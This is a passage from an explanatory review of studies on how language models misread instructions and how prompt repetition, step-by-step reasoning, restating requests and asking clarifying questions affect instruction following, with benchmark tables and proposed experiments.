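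Shaier and colleagues also had each model paraphrase the question and added the paraphrases to the prompt, but this brought no significant improvement. If a model has misread an instruction, its paraphrase may put the wrong reading into plainer words.

### Mixed results on small models in 2026

*PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) gives a less favourable picture of full repetition. The study compared several ways of repeating a prompt, mostly on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. In one condition, the model read the prompt twice, and the researchers then deleted the stored states of the first copy before the model answered.

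| Test | Prompt once | Prompt twice | Twice, then first copy deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.2% | 87.3% | 76.6% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 79.8% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 76.6% | 78.0% | 69.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.5% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 27.8% | 27.3% | 22.0% |
| Average of seven tests | 66.9% | 68.5% | 64.4% |

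Repeating the prompt helped on average but lowered the score on both tests of general knowledge. On MMLU, it also lowered the score of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from 2026, from 74.0% to 72.9%, but slightly raised the score of Llama 3.2-3B. The Google team's finding of no losses therefore doesn't hold for every model. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026.

Widjaja and colleagues propose repeating only about 15% of the prompt. A small added network picks the tokens it predicts will be most surprising to the model, and the prompt lists them again after "Pay attention to these key tokens". With this method, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 68.3%, almost as much as with full repetition. A list of isolated words doesn't show how they fit together in a sentence, so most of the average gain doesn't seem to require a full second reading.

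The last column of the table suggests that the model still uses the first copy when it answers, at least for some tasks. Deleting the first copy should have done little harm if the second had fully replaced it, but the score on mathematics problems dropped by nearly 11 points. Part of that drop may have occurred because the model had never had half of its context removed before. On MMLU, deleting the first copy made no difference to Qwen2.5-3B and raised Gemma 4 E4B's score to 74.5%.

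### A correct reading beside the wrong one

All these benchmarks count right answers. They don't test whether a model has dropped a wrong reading, and most of their questions contain no garden path. It is reasonable to infer that repetition may add a correct reading without removing the wrong one, because the first copy of the prompt stays in the context.

The model may also carry part of the misreading into the second copy. When it computes new states for the second "the deer", it can attend to the old states for "the deer" as well as to "ran into the woods". In six of the models that Ding tested, an outdated detail, such as the old day of a meeting, reached the answer in this way. The same could happen here, and deleting the first copy after the model has read the second would then not remove the misreading.

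Another of Ding's experiments gives a rough idea of how much it helps to flag a statement as wrong in advance. In the texts about the meeting, Ding replaced the model's states for the whole context with those from a version that began with "Mistake:". Among the eight models that had been pulled towards the old value, the median model kept about half of the pull, and individual models kept anywhere from none to all of it. This suggests that rereading a wrong statement with its correction in view might weaken the statement's influence without ending it, though the experiment didn't test repetition.

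Behaviour in long conversations fits this too. When Laban and Hayashi gave GPT-4o all the facts again at the end of a conversation, its score only partly recovered.

Whether repetition helps also depends on why the model failed. A second copy of the prompt might correct a misreading, for the reasons above, but it can't settle a choice that the prompt leaves open, as "Clean up the missing entries" does. A model that overrides an instruction has already understood it, so a second copy only adds emphasis. If a model loses track of a rule halfway through a long task, two copies at the start are about as far away as one, so a reminder during the task would make more sense.

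A user who notices the ambiguity can edit the original message to say "Before you save, the old version has to go." This is better than repeating the ambiguous wording because it prevents the misreading.

### What people gain from rereading

Xu and colleagues took the idea for RE2 from research on people, who often reread questions while learning or solving problems. But it is doubtful that rereading corrects misreadings of garden-path sentences. *Retracing the garden-path* (Christianson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports two large eye-tracking experiments that hid parts of the earlier text when readers tried to go back to it. Readers often misunderstood the garden-path sentences, and no measure of rereading predicted better comprehension. Few readers consistently returned to the words where the misreading began. The paper concludes that people reread such sentences more often to confirm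 a reading than to revise it.

Other studies give rereading a larger role. In *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors in reanalysis*, Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026) had 200 people read blurred text, using a mouse to sharpen a small area at a time. One sentence was "The boy licked the big round ball into the net", in which "licked" is probably a slip for "kicked". Readers tended to go back to the likely slip, even though nothing had seemed wrong there at first. The paper also cites a 2014 study in which people understood less when they couldn't look back.

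These findings don't necessarily conflict. A reader can go back to the right word and still keep the wrong interpretation, and a one-letter slip is easier to repair than a misreading of a whole sentence's structure. The findings do show why human rereading is weak support for repeating a prompt. A person chooses where to look again and may look for confirmation, while a model processes every word of the second copy, whether or not it detected a problem in the first.

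### A test with repeated garden paths

Researchers do not appear to have published a study that repeats a garden-path sentence to a language model and measures what remains of the wrong reading. Ding's residue formula could answer the question if each of its four sentences appeared twice:

$$\text{residue}_{2}=(L_{GP,GP}-L_{NB,NB})-(L_{CUE,CUE}-L_{NC,NC})$$

As before, $L$ is the model's preference for an object in a new sentence. $GP,GP$ means two copies of the garden-path sentence, and the other pairs are two copies of each of the three controls. Repeating the controls matters because a second copy also gives the model more evidence that this writer leaves out commas.

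The researchers would compare this residue with the residue after a single copy followed by an unrelated sentence of the same length. Without that comparison, a drop might only mean that the first copy's influence fades with distance. In a third condition, the garden-path sentence would be followed by a version with the comma, to test whether clearer wording reduces the residue more than an exact copy does.

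If the residue fell to about zero, the second reading would have replaced the first. If it stayed the same, the second copy would have had no effect on the old reading, even if it improved the model's answers to questions. The residue could also grow, because "hunted the deer" now appears twice, and that string alone left a sizeable effect in some of the stronger models.

A smaller but still positive residue would be the hardest result to interpret, and activation patching could help. Researchers would replace the states of "the deer" in the first copy with states from the version with a comma, and leave the second copy as the model had originally computed it. If the residue then disappeared, the wrong reading had persisted in the first copy alongside a correct one. If much of it remained, the second copy had probably picked up part of the misreading.

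To test whether lingering misreadings affect what an assistant does, and whether repeating the prompt helps, researchers could give an agent the command "Before you save the old version has to go" once, twice, or once with a comma after "save", and count how often it backs up the old version. Fewer backups after two copies than after one would show that repetition helps. If two copies still led to more backups than the version with the comma, the difference would show how much of the problem remained.

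## Reasoning, restating and asking before acting

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text comes after the whole request, as a second copy of the prompt would, and unlike a copy, it can add a missing comma, put the request in plainer words or point out a gap. But in Amouyal and colleagues' tests, reasoning first helped some models a great deal, made almost no difference to o4-mini and made Qwen3-8B much worse.

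### Reasoning about a garden path

DeepSeek-R1 shows users all of its reasoning, so researchers can read how it arrives at an interpretation. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave the model 114 of Amouyal and colleagues' garden-path sentences, each paired with a reversed version that has no garden path. For "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", for example, they asked whether the secretary typed the memo. They ran the set five times and measured the length of the reasoning.

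On average, R1 wrote about 200 to 300 more tokens for the garden paths than for their reversed versions, though in a sizeable minority of pairs it wrote more for the reversed version. It also wrote more about sentences that people found hard. The correlation between the length of its reasoning and the share of people who had answered correctly was −0.54 for the garden paths and −0.60 for the reversed sentences. The reversed sentences contain nothing to reanalyse, so length can't be a pure measure of reanalysis. R1 may write more when a question invites a guess, as this one does by mentioning a secretary and a memo.

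The analysis covers the length and form of the reasoning, not the share of right answers, so it can't show whether writing more helped. One printed example does contain a successful repair. The question was whether Jim bathed the child in "While Jim bathed the child giggled with delight", and R1 took 721 tokens to answer it:

1. It put a comma after "bathed", which would mean that Jim was taking a bath himself.
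2. It tried the comma after "the child" instead, and rejected that version because "giggled" would have no subject.
3. It recognised the sentence as a garden path.
4. It answered that Jim probably bathed himself.

R1's output still described the sentence as "ambiguous" and the conclusion as only likely, although the second step had left a single grammatical reading. The output also named this type of sentence, so R1 might do worse with a misleading instruction that doesn't look like a textbook example.

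A model that reasons at length does not necessarily read carefully. R1 wrote 782 tokens on the easy version, "The child giggled with delight while Jim bathed", mostly going back and forth over whether "bathed" needs an object. It wrote far more about sentences such as "More lawyers go to the gym on weekends than Adelle does", which sound fine but compare a number of people with one person. Asked who goes to the gym, R1 produced 3,759 tokens, kept repeating "But the question is who goes, so both", and settled on the lawyers and Adelle.

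Reasoning also leaves the misreading in the context alongside the correct reading. By the end of the example about Jim, the text contained both "While Jim bathed, the child giggled" and several mentions of Jim bathing the child. If Ding's results also hold after reasoning, later text could draw on either reading. That remains a guess, because Ding measured residue after plain sentences, not after a model had reasoned about them.

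### Following instructions after reasoning

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, asked whether reasoning helps models follow instructions. They tested 15 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints often depend on one another. The models either answered directly or first followed a prompt to "carefully think step by step about the constraints and conditions".

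Thinking about the constraints made the models worse at meeting them. Scores fell for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for every model on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 86.9% to 79.5%.

The losses were much smaller for models that had learned to reason in training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1's developers started from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its reasoning mode on and 90.6% with it off. Differences this small could be due to chance. The large losses in the other models are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which get much of their reasoning ability from training.

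Li and colleagues read the cases in which reasoning had changed the outcome and found that it tended to help with format and exact wording. One prompt asked for a cover letter that ended in a given phone number, with nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop when it answered without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it wrote that the number had to be the very last text, and it left the full stop out.

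Reasoning tended to hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke one. In the researchers' example of neglect, a prompt for a hotel advertisement ruled out commas and ended with a sentence telling the model to begin by repeating "the exact entire request above". Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated only the comma-free text above that sentence. With reasoning, it broke the rule by also repeating that sentence, which contains a comma.

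This could also be a misreading. In its reasoning, the model had described the task as repeating "the entire request", leaving out the word "above". If it then worked from that description, the reasoning caused the misreading rather than correcting it.

Another example raises a doubt about the scoring. Claude was asked to write a haiku in Italian without commas, and its poem had none. The researchers marked it as a failure because the reasoning contained commas, although they say they scored only the answer. If other answers were marked this way, the true losses are smaller than reported.

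They tried four remedies: showing the model a few corrected examples, having it check its draft against the instruction and revise it, letting it decide whether to reason, and having a separate classifier make that decision. The table gives IFEval scores for five of the models.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | With examples | Checks its draft | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
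| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 80.2% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 13.1% | 34.9% | 45.7% | 47.5% |

Checking the draft raised several models above their scores without reasoning, but it made the weakest models worse. On ComplexBench, which has more complicated instructions, it lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models. The classifier gave the most consistent results, though on IFEval it usually left a model slightly below its score without reasoning. Most of its benefit came from skipping reasoning where it would have done harm. When the models made this choice themselves, they often reasoned when they didn't need to.

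### Too little attention, or too much

Li and colleagues suspected that reasoning draws a model's attention away from the constraints, and devised a measure to test this:

1. GPT-4o marks the words in the prompt that state a constraint, such as "do not use any commas". Their positions form the set $C$.
2. For each word $t$ of the answer, the researchers take the attention weight $a_j^{(l,t)}$ that it gives to each marked word $j$ in layer $l$. (A layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, and they average these.)
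3. They average over the marked words, and then over all the words of the answer, $A$:

$$\beta^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}a_j^{(l,t)}$$

4. They subtract the value with reasoning from the value without it.

Suppose a constraint has four words, which receive weights of 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 from one word of the answer. The average is 0.02. If the whole answer averages 0.020 without reasoning and 0.012 with it, attention to the constraint has dropped by 0.008. (These numbers are invented.)

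In two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, attention dropped in most cases. The drop was larger when reasoning made the result worse than when reasoning improved it.

Some drop in attention to the constraint was bound to happen, because attention weights add up to 1 and the reasoning gives the model hundreds of extra words to spread them over. The measure also counts only attention to the constraint's original words in the prompt. If the reasoning restates the rule about commas and the model attends to that copy while answering, the measure falls even though attention to the rule may not have. The comparison between better and worse results is more informative, but it doesn't show that low attention caused the failures.

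Qi, Peng and colleagues found contrary evidence in a January 2026 study, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026). They took problems that a model had already solved and added five constraints that its own solution already met, on its length or method, for example. These constraints should not have lowered performance, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4% of the problems again, averaged over mathematics, code and questions that combine several facts, and GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3%.

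The constraints don't account for all of this loss. Because the researchers kept only problems the models had already solved, any change to the prompt was almost certain to lower the score. Six models lost an average of 5.4 points when the mathematics problems were reworded at greater length, compared with 10.6 points when constraints were added. A prompt that told the models to think first and then write an answer that met the constraints did not reliably help, and GLM-Z1-32B fell from 89.9% to 77.9% with it.

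On the mathematics problems, models attended to the constraints more when their answers failed than when they succeeded, and the gap widened towards the end of the answer. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Li and colleagues counted a broken constraint as a failure, while Qi and colleagues counted a wrong solution. A model might break a constraint because it attends to it too little, and get a problem wrong because it attends to the constraint too much. When Qi and colleagues told models to include certain keywords, the models did so more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

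Qi and colleagues also used a different measure. They looked only at the last four layers and counted how many of the most-attended words belong to a constraint, relative to the constraint's share of the text. Neither team changed a model's attention to see whether the outcome changed, so a model may equally well attend to a constraint because it is already having trouble with it.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

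To keep reasoning from going wrong, a user might try to direct it, for instance by asking the model to consider two readings of a request before choosing one. This works only if models follow instructions about how to reason. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open models do, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. It combined 300 questions with simple rules, such as a word limit, a particular language or no commas. In one condition, the rule applied to the reasoning that the model writes before its response. In the other, the model had to write out reasoning in the response and apply the rule there.

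The models followed the rule 57.3% of the time in the response but only 15.6% of the time in the reasoning before it. The highest rate in the reasoning was 25.0%, from Qwen3-235B. Results depended heavily on the rule. R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model wrote its reasoning entirely in capitals or in the JSON data format.

Misreading is an unlikely cause, because the same models followed the same rules much more often in their responses than in their reasoning. For example, R1 was asked to add 10 and 5 using fewer than five words of reasoning. It began by writing that the user wanted it to reason in under five words, which already broke the rule. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because developers reward right answers and pay little attention to the form of the reasoning. If so, the failure is a case of overriding.

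Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, but no model reached 45%. Part of the gain came from the word limit, which models met more easily because they wrote less the second time. Extra training on examples of compliant reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%.

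All these rules concern form, so models might respond better to an instruction about what to consider. Still, a user who wants to see two readings of a request would do better to ask for them in the response.

### Describing the problem before solving it

People who reason well about an unfamiliar problem often begin by working out what the problem is. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared about 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models with 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. The models most often started building a solution before describing the problem. In both groups, successful reasoning began with identifying the relevant features and constraints.

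The researchers then turned the order of steps found in successful reasoning into instructions. For a dilemma, the model had to name the conflicting values, list possible resolutions, and work out the consequences of each. This raised the accuracy of the strongest models by 18.8 points on dilemmas and 9.7 points on loosely defined problems in general, but weaker models lost accuracy. Because the instructions included several steps, the gains can't all be credited to describing the problem first.

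In the same comparison, people's reasoning became incoherent when it went wrong, while models' reasoning stayed highly coherent. A user who sees that a model's reasoning is coherent has therefore learned little about whether the model read the instructions correctly.

### Putting the request in other words

Restating a request is the simplest way to describe a problem before solving it. Many models do this without being asked, which may be why repeating the prompt adds so little when they reason. Whether restating helps depends on how accurate the restatement is and whether the model follows it. Claude's description of the hotel task left out the word "above". R1 restated the five-word limit correctly but didn't follow it, and the models in Kruthof's experiment similarly recited constraints that their proposals then broke.

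Rewording helped when Liu and colleagues replaced a whole conversation with a single request, but not when Shaier and colleagues added a paraphrase beside the original question. A restatement is more useful when the user sees it before the model acts. Suppose an agent receives the command "Before you save the old version has to go" and replies, "I'll back up the old version, then delete it and save the new one." The agent has no evidence that this plan is wrong, but the user can immediately see that the backup is a mistake. Repeating the command word for word would have hidden the mistake, so the restatement has to include what the agent will do.

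### Teaching a model to ask

When the request itself leaves a choice open, only the user knows the missing detail, so the agent has to ask for it. If the agent's question is vague, the user may not supply it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019 and a user who asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The user wants the figure for the end of 2019, which is 73,260.

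One model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, which was information the model already had, and the model answered 131,028. A model trained with the researchers' method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant. The user said the end of 2019, and the model gave the right figure.

CIGAsk rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps. A copy of the model, which stays fixed during training, estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the reply:

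$$\text{gain}=\ln P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{with reply})-\ln P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{without reply})$$

Suppose the copy gives 73,260 a probability of 0.30 before the reply and 0.90 once it knows the year. The gain is $\ln(0.90/0.30)\approx1.10$. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question earns about 0.33. If the reply to the vague question moves the probability only from 0.30 to 0.31, that question earns about 0.01. (The probabilities are invented.)

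This reward can teach a model what to ask, but it gives no signal when the model never asks. A second reward therefore depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus. The model also earns a reward for the accuracy of its final answer.

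The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions about financial reports. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| A prompt lets it choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
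| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Always asking was worse than never asking. The model that could choose for itself asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. CIGAsk did much better, but it still asked for clarification on 26% of the clear questions, which make up about 84% of this data set. Out of 1,000 questions, a model with these rates would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so three in five of its requests would be unnecessary.

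The rewards had different effects. Without the ambiguity reward, the model asked for clarification on only 17.1% of ambiguous questions. It was also more likely to answer its own question without waiting for the user, or to restate the request instead of asking. Without the information reward, it still asked for clarification on 76.3% of ambiguous questions, but its answers after asking were less accurate (0.700 against 0.768).

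GPT-4o played the user in these experiments. It had complete information about what the user wanted and cooperated fully, which real users don't always do. The researchers tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the training needs data in which the ambiguous requests are already labelled.

Larger models may need less training. Matsnev (2026) used only a prompt to get five models, including GPT-5.1, to separate two kinds of uncertainty in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. At each step, the agent numerically rated its confidence in its next action and, separately, its doubt about the request. An agent looking for a shirt may be unsure because the shop has many similar ones or because the user never mentioned a colour, and only the second is a reason to ask. If the doubt about the request passed a threshold, the agent had to ask.

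In a simulated household where half the tasks lacked a necessary detail, this raised a combined score for asking when needed and only when needed by an average of 73% across the five models, compared with a prompt that asked for a single confidence rating. However, the method relies on the agent's own estimate, which will show no doubt when the agent has confidently misread a request.

### Which causes each remedy can reach

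None of these studies sorted failures into misreading, gap-filling, overriding and losing track, so the entries below are inferences from how each remedy works and from the examples.

| Remedy | Misreading | Gap-filling | Overriding | Losing track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | May correct it or introduce one | May reveal the gap but can't settle it | Helps with some habits, strengthens others | May help if it repeats the rule, but adds text before the answer |
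| Restating the plan to the user | Yes, if the user spots the mistake | Yes, if the plan includes the guess | Little | Little |
| Asking the user | Only if the question touches the misread point | Yes | No | No |
| Checking the draft | Unlikely, since the check may use the same reading | Only if the check questions the guess | Often | Often |

Asking works well for "Clean up the missing entries", because the agent can detect that the words allow two results. It works poorly for "Before you save the old version has to go", which has only one grammatical reading, because an agent that has settled on a wrong reading has no reason to ask. If the agent checks its work afterwards, it will find the backup that its misreading called for and report success.
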